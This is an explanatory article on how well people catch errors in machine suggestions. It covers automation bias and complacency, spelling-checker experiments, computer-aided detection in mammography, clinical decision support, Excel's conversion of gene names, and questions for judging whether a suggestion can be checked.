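# Human checking of machine suggestions: spelling checkers, clinical decision support and automation complacency

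## What it means to check a machine's suggestion

Many computer systems produce suggestions that a person must accept, change or reject. A spelling checker underlines a word, prescribing software warns that two drugs interact, or a language model drafts a contract. The person who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes is the *reviewer*. Research on how well reviewers catch mistakes began with control rooms and cockpits, but most of its terms can be explained with two simpler examples, a misspelled word and an X-ray image.

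Suppose a writer types "recieve". The spelling checker does not find it in its word list and underlines it in red. When she clicks on the word, the checker suggests "receive". She compares the two spellings, recognises the second as correct and accepts it. If she is unsure, she can look the word up in a dictionary in a few seconds.

In a breast screening programme, a specialist known as a reader examines a woman's mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Some readers use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) drew on a case study of one such tool. A mark from this tool means only that the reader should look at the area. It is not a diagnosis, and a reader who had decided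 on a recall before seeing the marks was not supposed to drop it afterwards. If the software marks a small bright spot, the reader looks again and has to decide whether it could be cancer. The reader can't look up the answer, as a writer can look up a spelling in a dictionary. Only further tests can settle the question, and the woman has them only if the reader recalls her.

Both people make the final decision about a machine's suggestion. They differ in *verification effort*, the time and work it takes to find out whether a suggestion is right.

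### What the tool leaves to the person

Tools also differ in how much they do before a person reviews the result. A phone that changes "teh" to "the" doesn't alert the writer, so she has to notice the change before she can judge it. Industrial plants have had the same problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

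A flag, such as a spelling checker's red underline or a mark on a mammogram, draws attention to a possible problem. The reviewer still has to judge whether anything is wrong and find the remedy. A recommendation also proposes a remedy, such as replacing a word or lowering a dose. The reviewer can then test the proposed remedy instead of having to find one, although testing it properly may mean working out the answer anyway.

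When a machine produces a finished draft, such as a letter or a block of code from a language model, it does the whole task and marks nothing for the reviewer to check. Good and bad sentences look alike, so she has to search the entire draft for errors and omissions. One word processor may do all four of these things within a paragraph, and the user's task changes each time, usually without her noticing.

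### Four outcomes and two errors

Flags are the easiest case to analyse. A real problem may or may not exist, and the software may or may not raise a flag, which gives four possible outcomes. The reviewer can make a mistake after any of them.

| Outcome | In a text | On a mammogram | How the reviewer can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | "recieve", underlined | A cancer with a mark on it | Dismisses the flag |
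| Miss | "form" typed for "from", no underline | A cancer without a mark | Overlooks the problem: an *omission error* |
| False alarm | An unusual surname, underlined | Healthy tissue with a mark on it | Acts on the flag: a *commission error* |
| Correct silence | A sound word, no underline | Healthy tissue without a mark | Sees a problem where none exists |

A tool's *sensitivity* is the share of real problems that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound cases that it leaves alone. The tool and the reviewer also have a combined sensitivity and specificity, which are the figures that matter to a woman being screened. Alberdi and colleagues therefore insist on assessing the pair as one system.

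A reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem that the machine did not flag, and a commission error by following a wrong suggestion. Commission errors can occur without a false alarm, because the machine may flag a real problem but suggest the wrong fix. If a spelling checker correctly underlines "definately" but offers "defiantly", a writer who accepts the suggestion replaces one mistake with a worse one that the checker will not underline. When a machine produces a finished draft, the two errors overlap, because a reviewer who leaves in a false sentence has both followed a wrong suggestion and missed an unflagged problem.

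In 2004 the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished between the two behaviours behind these errors, and Alberdi and colleagues adopt his distinction. *Compliance* is acting on a warning, and *reliance* is doing nothing because there is no warning. A reader who would have passed the mammogram anyway has not relied on the machine. Both behaviours are usually sensible, but undue compliance produces commission errors and undue reliance produces omission errors.

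The same person can show low compliance and high reliance. Suppose the makers of a CAD tool set it to mark nearly every cancer, which means it also marks a lot of healthy tissue. A reader who learns this will rightly give little weight to any single mark and a good deal to the absence of marks. Alberdi and colleagues call this kind of reliance "normative" because it fits a rational way of deciding, but it will still lead her to miss a cancer that the software misses.

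Much of the literature uses broader terms. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong suggestions, which includes trusting the machine when it fails to flag a problem. *Under-reliance* means rejecting right suggestions. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley made a similar distinction in 1997, calling the first *misuse* of automation and the second *disuse*. They added *abuse* for technology that designers introduce without due regard for the people who have to work with it. An example of disuse is a plant Bainbridge knew of, where the operators switched the automated process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

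### From the control room to the cockpit

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about people who monitor automated plants. In her account, the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the automation. But experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

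Aviation researchers began studying the problem in the 1990s, as computers took over more navigation and fault diagnosis. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They tested pilots in simulated flights with airline-style cockpit automation, where both kinds of error were possible, and the pilots made both. But a pilot who missed a fault in the simulator might have missed it without automation too, so testing the idea required a comparison group.

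In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over the eight flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended the response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

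Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against about 84. By Skitka's averages, the aided group gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving their overall results once it failed on roughly one event in five.

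On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so too much trust in the aid does not seem to explain their errors. Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

A further experiment in Skitka's report tested remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive, and telling students that they must verify every directive made no measurable difference to either error. Explaining the two errors to students beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. A plausible reason is that a forewarned person can doubt a wrong directive but has nothing to doubt when an announcement is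 missing.

The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and pressing a wrong button had no consequences for them, so we should not assume the same rates for working pilots or doctors. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, because both faced the same six events on the same screen and the students with help missed far more of them.

### Automation bias and complacency

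For judging a human check, the most useful definition of *automation bias* is the tendency to make omission and commission errors that one would not have made without the machine. Establishing it requires comparing how people perform with and without the machine. For example, a reviewer who overlooks a typing error has shown automation bias only if she would have caught it on her own.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It describes how people monitor, while automation bias describes the errors they make, and either can occur without the other. A reader who barely glances at the unmarked parts of a mammogram is complacent even if the software misses nothing. Another reader shows automation bias without complacency if she searches the whole image, finds a doubtful spot, and decides against a recall she would otherwise have made because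 the software did not mark it. Alberdi and colleagues found such effects among readers who said they mistrusted the software, which is one reason researchers dispute whether "complacency" is a fair word.

The problem persists with newer tools than those on which psychologists first studied it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It describes the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This wording fits commission errors better than omission errors, since a person who makes an omission error may never have met any contradictory information, though the report's examples include both.

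In a recent randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The finding about effort matters most for anyone designing a check, because a form can make disagreement easy or hard. A form that takes one click to accept a suggestion but a paragraph of justification to reject it adds to the errors.

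Bengio and colleagues are cautious about remedies. They mention making people more accountable for their decisions, varying the task so that users stay engaged, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too heavily on an AI system. Such measures work better for some tasks, users and settings than for others. Researchers also have little data on how people use these systems in practice, and few studies have followed users for long.

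### Suggestions without reasons

Much of the evidence on human checking comes from medicine, where a failed check can do serious harm. *Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional form, in which the software matches the patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and presents the result to a clinician, who decides. It may warn a doctor that a new prescription interacts with an old one, prompt an intensive-care nurse to measure a patient's blood glucose, or list possible diagnoses. By 2017, about 40% of US hospitals had advanced clinical decision support.

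Such systems work in two ways. Some apply rules that people wrote, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. A doctor who doubts the warning can ask for the rule and the study behind it, and Sutton and colleagues advise designers to include scientific references in the messages where they can. Other systems use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from past cases. These have no written rule for the doctor to consult, and Sutton and colleagues count the difficulty of understanding their logic among the main obstacles to using them. In 2020, they wrote that these systems were not yet in widespread use.

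Bainbridge anticipated the difficulty even for machines that follow explicit rules, and concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A computer can apply its rules faster than a person can follow and can take more factors into account, so nobody can check its working in real time. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

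A writer can check a suggested spelling without knowing the reason for it. Most writers could not say why English puts the "e" before the "i" in "receive", and the software's word list provides no reason either. But a writer can compare the suggestion with her memory of the word or with a dictionary, both of which are independent of the software. Someone reading a mammogram has much less to compare a suggestion with. The software only marks a spot, and she may sense that a spot looks wrong without being able to say why. She can compare the mark with her own trained judgement, but that may well fail on the same difficult images as the software does. It is therefore unclear whether she can usefully check a suggestion when neither she nor the software provides a reason for it.

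## What spelling checkers do to the people who use them

A spelling checker is one of the easiest machines to check, because spellings are quick to look up. If people still make errors with it that they would have avoided alone, the difficulty of verification cannot fully explain those errors. Spelling is also convenient to study, because a researcher can plant errors in a text, give it to volunteers and count the errors that remain.

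### How a checker finds errors

*Spellchecking by computer* (Mitton, 1996) describes the most popular method of checking spelling, which is to look up every word of a text in a stored dictionary and treat any word that is not there as an error. The method ignores the neighbouring words and has no information about what the writer meant. It misses the error in a letter that recommends "the complete role-out" of a product, where the writer meant "roll-out", because "role" and "out" are both words. Mitton calls such mistakes *real-word errors*. One of his examples is a restaurant company developing "a chain of French-style brassieres".

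To propose a correction, the checker searches the dictionary for words that resemble the misspelling, which works well for typing slips. In the large text files that Mitton cites, between 80% and 95% of wrong spellings had one wrong letter, one missing letter, one extra letter or two neighbouring letters swapped, so the intended word is usually among a few close matches. The checker does worse when the writer has spelled a word by its sound. Most people who read "We got cort in the rain" see at once that the writer meant "caught", but the checker may not suggest it because the two spellings have little in common. The checker does catch the extra "n" in "innoculation", which many people would overlook. Since people and dictionaries tend to fail on different words, there is good reason to use both.

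### How large should the dictionary be?

A larger dictionary causes fewer false alarms, because it contains more of the rare words that people use correctly. It also causes more misses, because more errors happen to match a word in it. For example, a checker will flag "The wether was glorious" unless its dictionary includes "wether", which means a castrated ram.

Peterson (1986), in *A note on undetected typing errors*, recommended small word lists fitted to the topic of the text. Kukich's (1992) survey, *Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, gives the calculation behind his advice. Peterson worked out the single typing slips possible in each word of a 350,000-word list and found that only about half a percent of them produced another word on the list. But this figure gives every word equal weight. Short words turn into other words much more easily ("sat" becomes "set", "sit" or "sad"),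 and people type them much more often. When Peterson allowed for how often people use each word, he estimated that 2% of typing errors would go undetected with a small dictionary, 10% with one of 50,000 words and almost 16% with the full 350,000.

Three years later Damerau and Mays challenged his recommendation, using more than 22 million words of real text. They found that enlarging a dictionary from the 50,000 most frequent words to the 60,000 most frequent removed 1,348 false alarms and added only 23 misses. The two results are compatible because Peterson estimated what share of slips would escape, whereas Damerau and Mays counted how often writers used a rare word on purpose, which was nearly always. On their figures the larger dictionary is better unless a miss does at least about 59 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss seems unlikely to do that much harm in a private letter,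 but it might on a medicine label.

Peterson's estimates also leave out people who don't know the right spelling. Mitton collected about 4,000 errors from the free writing of pupils of school-leaving age, and 40% of them were real-word errors. Often the pupil had written one familiar word in place of another, as in "He name was Mrs Williams". A checker with a dictionary of any sensible size would miss these errors, because the dictionary would include the words written by mistake.

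A checker can detect some real-word errors if it also uses the surrounding words. Mitton describes a 1991 IBM experiment in which a program compared the probability of a sentence such as "The thief licked the lock" with the probabilities of similar sentences, including the one with "picked". The experimenters had to tell the program what error rate to assume. With a high rate, it made many corrections, but a lot of them were wrong. With a low rate, its corrections were nearly always right, but it left many errors alone. Using context therefore improved the trade-off between misses and false alarms but did not remove it.

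Microsoft later built its own contextual checker, and its developers tested it on a well-known comic poem full of wrong words that sound right. It caught four errors and suggested the wrong word for one of them. Microsoft's *update people still smarter than computers* defends the result, arguing that people rarely type "eye" for "I" by accident and that the developers designed the checker for errors people do make. This defence is reasonable, but a writer who sees no underline still can't tell which errors the developers had in mind.

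### Editing a letter with the software on

In 2005 Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and three colleagues published an experiment on how people use an imperfect spelling and grammar checker. Sixty-five students, 33 undergraduates and 32 graduates, edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 of them with the checker on and 28 with it off. The researchers had planted 15 items in the letter. Five were errors that Word flagged, five were correct passages that Word flagged, and five were errors that Word did not flag, such as "role-out". The researchers split the students at the median verbal score on university admissions tests into 33 strong and 32 weak writers, then counted the errors of each type that remained after editing.

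With the software on, both groups left fewer of the errors that Word flags. The weak writers did much worse than the strong ones without the software but equally well with it.

Strong and weak writers did about equally well on the correct passages with the software off, but both did far worse with it on, because they followed its false alarms and introduced errors. The researchers had expected only the weak writers to be misled. One bad suggestion can also lead to another. In the researchers' example, Word underlines "regression" in "Multiple regression was run" and suggests "regressions". If the writer accepts, Word underlines "was" and suggests "were". If she accepts again, the sentence is grammatical and has no underlines, but its meaning is wrong, because multiple regression is a single statistical method.

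Without the software, strong writers found many more of the errors that Word misses than weak writers did. With it on, strong writers left about twice as many of these errors in the text as they did without it, and did no better than weak writers. The weak writers' results hardly changed, according to the summary in Gadala's doctoral thesis (2017). Gadala also points out that Alberdi and colleagues found a similar pattern among people reading mammograms.

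These errors can be called automation bias because the study included a comparison group of students who worked without the software. But dividing the 65 students by writing skill and software use left only about 16 in each group, and each student edited the letter under only one condition. The direction of the results is therefore more certain than their exact size.

Galletta and his colleagues thought good writers did worse because they trusted the software too much and behaved as if they were lazy, no longer looking for errors it had missed. Alberdi and colleagues offered another explanation, in which the good writer does keep looking. She hesitates over "role-out" but accepts it because the checker hasn't underlined it, just as a mammogram reader dismisses a doubtful spot that the software hasn't marked. A weak writer would not have hesitated over the word, so the missing underline makes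 no difference to him.

These two accounts call for different remedies, though a count of remaining errors can't show which is right. A lazy writer needs a reason to read the whole text, while a hesitant one needs to know that a dictionary-based checker doesn't test whether "role" is the right word, so a missing underline is no evidence that it is. Galletta and his colleagues suggested a warning label, though they doubted that any manufacturer would add one. A label that said only "this software makes mistakes" would be of little use to the hesitant writer.

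### Does the checker help on balance?

The software got 10 of the 15 planted items in the letter wrong. This design is sensible for comparing the three types of item, because it provides enough of each. But with this mix, the total number of errors in the experiment does not show whether people write better or worse with a checker in ordinary use, because that depends on how often the checker is right.

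An invented example shows how much the mix matters. Suppose an editor working alone overlooks 20% of all errors and never spoils a correct passage. With the checker on, she corrects every error it flags, overlooks 40% of the errors it misses, and spoils 40% of the correct passages it flags. The table applies these rates to a letter with the experiment's mix and to a long report with a more ordinary one.

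| | Letter | Long report |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the checker flags | 5 | 40 |
| Errors that the checker misses | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Errors left, checker off | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 |
| Errors left, checker on | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 |

The editor behaves the same way in both columns, but the checker doubles her errors in the letter and cuts them by a third in the report. Given her habits, each correct flag reduces her errors by 0.2 on average, each miss adds 0.2 and each false alarm adds 0.4. The checker helps as long as the correct flags outnumber the misses plus twice the false alarms.

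If she checked essays like those of Mitton's pupils, with 100 errors of which 40 are real words, she would leave 20 errors when working alone. With the checker she would leave 16, plus any correct words she spoils, and ten false alarms would be enough to cancel the gain. People deciding whether a checker is worth having in their office need counts like these from their own documents.

The distinction matters because the best-known figures from this research are totals, and they come from an earlier report. *Study: Spell-check can worsen writing*, a 2003 Associated Press story carried by CNN, described 33 undergraduates proofreading a one-page business letter. Without the software, students with higher verbal scores made five errors on average and students with lower scores made 12.3. With it, the averages were 16 and 17. These undergraduates probably later formed half of the published sample,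 but the averages of 16 and 17 are above the maximum of 15 errors in the published scoring.

In a conference paper from the same year, *Cognitive fit and an intelligent agent for a word processor*, Galletta, Everard and colleagues (2003) also tested 33 undergraduates with five items of each type, and concluded that the software improved performance in general. It is hard to see how both accounts of the same total could be right, so the published results by type of error are a safer guide than either.

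Other studies suggest that checkers help when they can detect most of the errors. In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* (2017), 64 college students corrected a prepared story and wrote one of their own. With a checker, they made fewer spelling errors in their own stories but no fewer homophone errors (confusing words that sound alike). In the prepared story, the checker helped poor spellers more than good ones. Poor spellers were also more likely to say that they put less effort into spelling when they had a checker.

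Spelling checkers help partly by drawing attention to mistakes that people already know how to correct. Gadala's thesis describes a 2004 experiment in which Figueredo and Varnhagen gave people an unmarked essay and then a copy with every error marked. Average spellers had failed to notice a third of the errors that they went on to correct in the marked copy. Some of these corrections may have been good guesses, since marking a word with only one doubtful letter largely reveals where the error is. Still, the result helps explain why an underline alone can be useful to someone who spells well.

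Gadala also describes a master's thesis by Gray (2012) that separates the effect of having a checker from the effect of its mistakes. Readers worked without a checker, then with a perfect one, and then with one that made errors. Nobody did worse with the perfect checker. The imperfect one helped the weaker readers, but half of the stronger ones did worse with it. Everyone seems to have gone through the three stages in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the last stage. Still, the split between strong and weak readers agrees with Galletta's.

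### Fitting the checker to the writer

If false alarms and misses harm some writers more than others, a setting that suits one writer may not suit another. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) tested this idea in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*. An *alerting threshold* is the minimum estimated probability of an error at which the tool raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

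The 47 participants, mostly students, each edited four passages of about 650 words, two easy and two with harder words. The researchers simulated a checker that highlighted words in red without suggesting corrections. It had two settings, one sensitive and one more specific, and each participant used each setting on one easy and one difficult passage.

| Passage and setting | Misspellings flagged | Sound words flagged |
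|---|---|---|
| Easy, sensitive | 13 of 13 | 9 |
| Easy, specific | 7 of 13 | 3 |
| Difficult, sensitive | 17 of 17 | 12 |
| Difficult, specific | 10 of 17 | 5 |

The researchers chose the words so that changing the checker's setting changed the balance between misses and false alarms but not the total number of mistakes, which was nine in an easy passage and 12 in a difficult one.

On average, the settings made little difference. In an easy passage, participants left 6.8 errors with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the specific one. In a difficult passage, they left 11.6 and 12.0. But the effect of the setting depended on the editor's skill and the difficulty of the passage. On easy passages, the stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the specific one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive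 setting, and the setting made little difference to the stronger ones.

The 30% figure is the result for one group on one kind of passage. The researchers ran eight tests of whether the better setting depended on ability, and only one was statistically significant. That test measured ability by the errors people left in the same four passages, and the result was no longer significant when the researchers used a separate dictation test instead. There is better evidence that the best setting depends on ability and difficulty together, which three out of four tests supported. So the experiment gives fair grounds for thinking that no single setting is best for everybody, but not for a rule about who should have which setting. Gadala and colleagues say that organisations would have to work out such rules by testing each tool on its own users and tasks.

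In the dictation test, the better spellers left 23 of the 60 misspellings across the four passages uncorrected, compared with about 36 for the poorer spellers. But they turned almost as many correctly spelled words into misspellings, 7.3 against 7.6. As in Galletta's experiment, skill with words helped people find errors but did little to protect them from false alarms.

Letting people choose their own setting may not remove the need for rules. At the end of the experiment, 35 participants said which version of the checker they preferred, and they were not significantly more likely to name the one that had helped them. Good spellers chose no better than poor ones, and a large difference between the settings was no easier to recognise than a small one. This may be because false alarms appear on the screen in red, whereas a writer never learns about an error that she and the checker have both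 missed unless somebody else points it out. Nobody had told the participants their scores, so feedback might improve such choices. But Gadala and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Lehto and colleagues in which people who could adjust the threshold of a warning system moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

### Corrections that nobody reviews

In these experiments, the text stayed the same until the writer changed it, but some software changes text itself without marking the change. The best-documented case comes from genetics. Researchers often keep lists of genes in Microsoft Excel, and some human genes used to have names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1. When a researcher typed or imported these names, Excel's default settings converted them to the dates "2-Sep" and "1-Mar". Changing the cell back to text does not restore the name, because Excel has already stored the date as a number.

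Barry Zeeberg and colleagues warned biologists about the problem in 2004. In 2016 Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta published a scan of the Excel files that accompany papers in 18 journals. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in such files, 704 (about 20%) contained converted names. In 2021 Ziemann and other colleagues scanned a broader set of articles and found such errors in 3,436 of 11,117 (31%). The two scans covered different journals, so the higher figure does not prove that errors had become more common, but the problem clearly persisted 17 years after the 2004 warning.

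Anyone who sees "2-Sep" in a list of genes can easily tell that it is wrong. But the cell may be one among thousands, nothing draws attention to it, and the researcher has no reason to think the software has changed anything. Authors, referees and editors all had the chance to notice the errors in these papers, but either none of them did or nobody acted on them.

In 2020 the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves the names of human genes, announced new guidelines that took account of the problem. SEPT2 became SEPTIN2 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1, which Excel does not read as dates. The new names do not correct the files that researchers had already published. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting that lets users switch off some automatic conversions, but researchers won't look for it unless they know about the problem.

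## Deciding whether a suggestion can be checked at all

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for screening mammograms in 1998. According to *Radiologists perceptions of computer aided detection versus double reading*, CAD was meant to serve as the equivalent of a "spell checker". In WRAL's local news report *Hospitals turning to computers to assist in detecting breast cancer*, the New York doctor Paul Tartter also compared CAD to a spell checker because it flags suspicious areas of an X-ray. In Worthy (2010), *Computer-Aided Detection Can Improve Results for Mammography, MRI*, James Ruiz, a radiologist in Baton Rouge, explains why the comparison works by saying that people overlook mistakes, but "you will know it is misspelled once you see it".

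Ruiz is right about misspelled words, but it is less clear that a radiologist knows a cancer once she sees it. In the same interview, he said that most CAD marks are unimportant and that he can ignore them, but this is safe only if he can tell which ones matter. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

A 2003 experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, gives some idea of how often radiologists wrongly reject a mark. Nineteen radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms with and without CAD. The sets included 31 that the original readers had passed, from women whose cancers were then found between screening rounds. CAD marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31, so radiologists who recognised every marked cancer would have identified at least 52% of the cancers. They identified 42% with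 CAD and 32% without it. Even if they found none of the unmarked cancers, they rejected nearly a fifth of the correct marks. With CAD they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%. The images were difficult, since other readers had already passed them, but readers most need help with difficult images.

Health Imaging's *Breast CAD Sharpens Mammo Practice* suggests two reasons why mammogram readers dismiss a correct mark. The spot may look harmless, or the image may have so many false marks that they discount them all. Neither reason has a close equivalent in spelling. A writer who looks carefully at "recieve" will usually see that it is wrong, even if the checker has also underlined many correctly spelled surnames.

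The difference also affects what a mark means. *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* (Barnes, 2008) describes a radiologist at a 2008 conference who objected to the idea that a mark should not make the reader more suspicious of the spot. "That is exactly what CAD is for," he said. He would be wrong if looking at the spot settled the matter, because the mark's only use would then be to get the reader to look. But if she is still unsure after looking, and the software marks cancers more often than it marks healthy tissue, the mark is evidence too. She then has to decide how much weight to give it, which a writer checking a word in a dictionary never has to do.

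### Four questions about a suggestion

Anyone setting up a human check can ask four questions about the suggestion and the person who will review it:

- Can she recognise a right answer when she sees one?
- Can she see the evidence independently of the tool?
- Is checking much cheaper than doing the task afresh?
- Does she later learn who was right?

If she cannot recognise a right answer, she has no basis for accepting or rejecting anything. Independent evidence matters because a reviewer who sees only the tool's summary of a patient's record can't notice what the summary left out. (US rules on medical software include a related test, whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.)

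Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,051, but only a moment to confirm that 83 times 97 does. Many suggestions are not like this. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the tool saves no time unless the reviewer skips the check, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to skip it. The reviewer also needs feedback, because without it neither she nor her employer can find out whether her rejections are any good.

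| Suggestion | Recognise a right answer? | See the evidence independently? | Much cheaper than starting afresh? | Learn who was right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling flag | Usually | Yes: the text and a dictionary | Yes | At once, by looking it up |
| Mark on a mammogram | Often, but less so on difficult images | Yes: the same image | For the marked area, but not for the rest of the image | After a recall; otherwise late or never |
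| Drug-interaction alert | Yes as to whether the drugs interact; less often as to whether it matters for this patient | Yes, if the list of drugs is complete | Yes, for the interaction itself | Rarely: one unharmed patient proves little |
| Risk score of 12% | No | In part: the patient, but not the past cases behind the score | No: she would have to make her own estimate | Not from one patient |
| Language model's diagnosis | Sometimes: a wrong diagnosis may also fit the symptoms | Yes, if she examines the patient herself | Only if a quick test can settle it | Sometimes, if she follows the patient up |
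| Legal citation | Yes | Yes: the published judgment | Yes | At once, by looking it up |

These answers are for a competent reviewer with enough time, and they may differ for other reviewers. A poor speller may not recognise the right spelling, and a doctor who has only the patient's record has no independent evidence about the patient's symptoms.

Some suggestions contain two claims, one much easier to check than the other. A doctor can look up whether two drugs interact, but whether the interaction matters may depend on the dose, the patient's kidneys and what else she could prescribe. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, but he has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. A reviewer who checks only the easy claim may think she has checked the whole suggestion.

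A suggestion can sometimes be turned into one that is easier to check. If a language model suggests that a patient has an underactive thyroid, the doctor can order a blood test instead of judging the model's reasoning. This works only when a suitable test exists and is cheap and harmless enough to use every time the model suggests the diagnosis. A mark on a mammogram may need a biopsy to resolve, so a radiologist can't investigate every mark.

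Even an inaccurate tool may be useful when the reviewer can easily recognise the answer. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites interviews with pathologists, some of whom wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image. One said, "You can just look at it and it doesn't have to be very accurate." That is true as long as the pathologist can judge those areas by eye and still examines the rest of the image.

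Reading mammograms has also been compared to the *Where's Waldo?* books, in which children search crowded pictures for a man in a distinctive outfit. *Computer-aided detection in mammography* calls this "not a bad analogy" but says that Waldo and the crowd would have to be black and white, he would appear in perhaps four of every 1,000 pictures, and the reader could lose her house for missing him. At that rate, she would see only 20 Waldos in 5,000 pictures, so she would have few chances to learn from her misses. Even with these corrections, the analogy has the same problem as the spelling comparison, because it assumes that anyone who finds Waldo knows it is him.

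### Why researchers still use spelling

Recognising a cancer is much harder than recognising a misspelling, but researchers interested in mammography also run experiments on spelling, partly because they are convenient. Gadala and colleagues give a theoretical reason as well. Both tasks involve searching a still image for a pattern and deciding how to respond. Although the brain may detect a misspelling and a tumour in quite different ways, in both cases the reviewer has to combine the strength of her own impression with her experience of how often the tool misses things or raises false alarms, and she may do this in much the same way. The similar results that Galletta and Alberdi found among editors and mammogram readers support this idea.

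Gadala and colleagues conclude from this argument that spelling experiments can suggest which mechanisms to look for, but that several mechanisms may have opposing effects, and the balance between them may differ from one tool to another. They give the example of a collision warning in a car. Novice drivers miss more dangers than experts, which is a reason to make the warning more sensitive for them, but they may also brake dangerously hard at false alarms, which is a reason to make it less sensitive. A wet road strengthens both reasons, because drivers see less and skid more easily. Similarly, an experiment on editors can't predict how many cancers a group of radiologists will miss.

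The spelling study also shows why it matters what researchers count as a success. Gadala and colleagues scored participants both on detecting an error and on producing the right word. An editor who changed "ellicit" to "elicit" where the sentence needed "illicit" succeeded only at the first. Something similar happens in mammography. They cite a 2008 study by Alberdi and others in which 13.5% of decisions to recall a patient rested on features other than those of the actual cancer. A radiologist might, for example, recall a woman with a mass in her right breast because of something he saw in the left. Most studies would count that as a cancer found, though a biopsy of the left breast would probably miss it.

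Spelling experiments therefore measure how people react to flags, and to their absence, more than whether people can recognise the answer. Errors are also far more common in these experiments than cancers are in screening, so the participants knew there was plenty to find.

### Checking an answer without knowing how the machine reached it

Checking a suggestion is different from understanding how the machine produced it. A lawyer who knows nothing about language models can still look up a case that a model has cited. A doctor may fully understand a simple risk score that adds points for age, past admissions and number of medicines, but be unable to tell whether its answer is right for her patient.

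Suppose the score gives a patient a 12% chance of returning to hospital as an emergency within 30 days. Whether or not he returns, the outcome is consistent with the score, because 12 in 100 such patients are expected to return. A single patient's outcome can refute only a score of 0% or 100%.

A group of patients can refute the score. Of 500 patients who score 12%, we should expect 500 × 0.12 = 60 to return. If the score is right and the patients' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation, or how far the count typically strays from 60 by chance, is the square root of 500 × 0.12 × 0.88, which is about 7. The count should then fall between about 46 and 74 in roughly 95% of such groups. A count of 90 would be about four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 groups. That would discredit the score for patients like these, and we could tell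 without knowing how the score works.

An individual doctor will seldom see enough patients to do this. If the score is correct, we should expect six of 50 patients with the same score to return, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Nine returns would be a rate of 18%, the same as 90 out of 500. But a correct score would produce nine or more returns about one time in seven, so the doctor would have little reason to suspect it. The hospital has to check this kind of score by recording outcomes and adding them up across all its doctors.

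Even a total that matched the prediction exactly would not show that the score was right for each patient. If half of the 500 patients had a true risk of 4% and the other half a true risk of 20%, we would expect 10 returns from the first half and 50 from the second, which again makes 60. A doctor who could tell the two halves apart would have good reason to depart from the score, but she could not learn this from the total.

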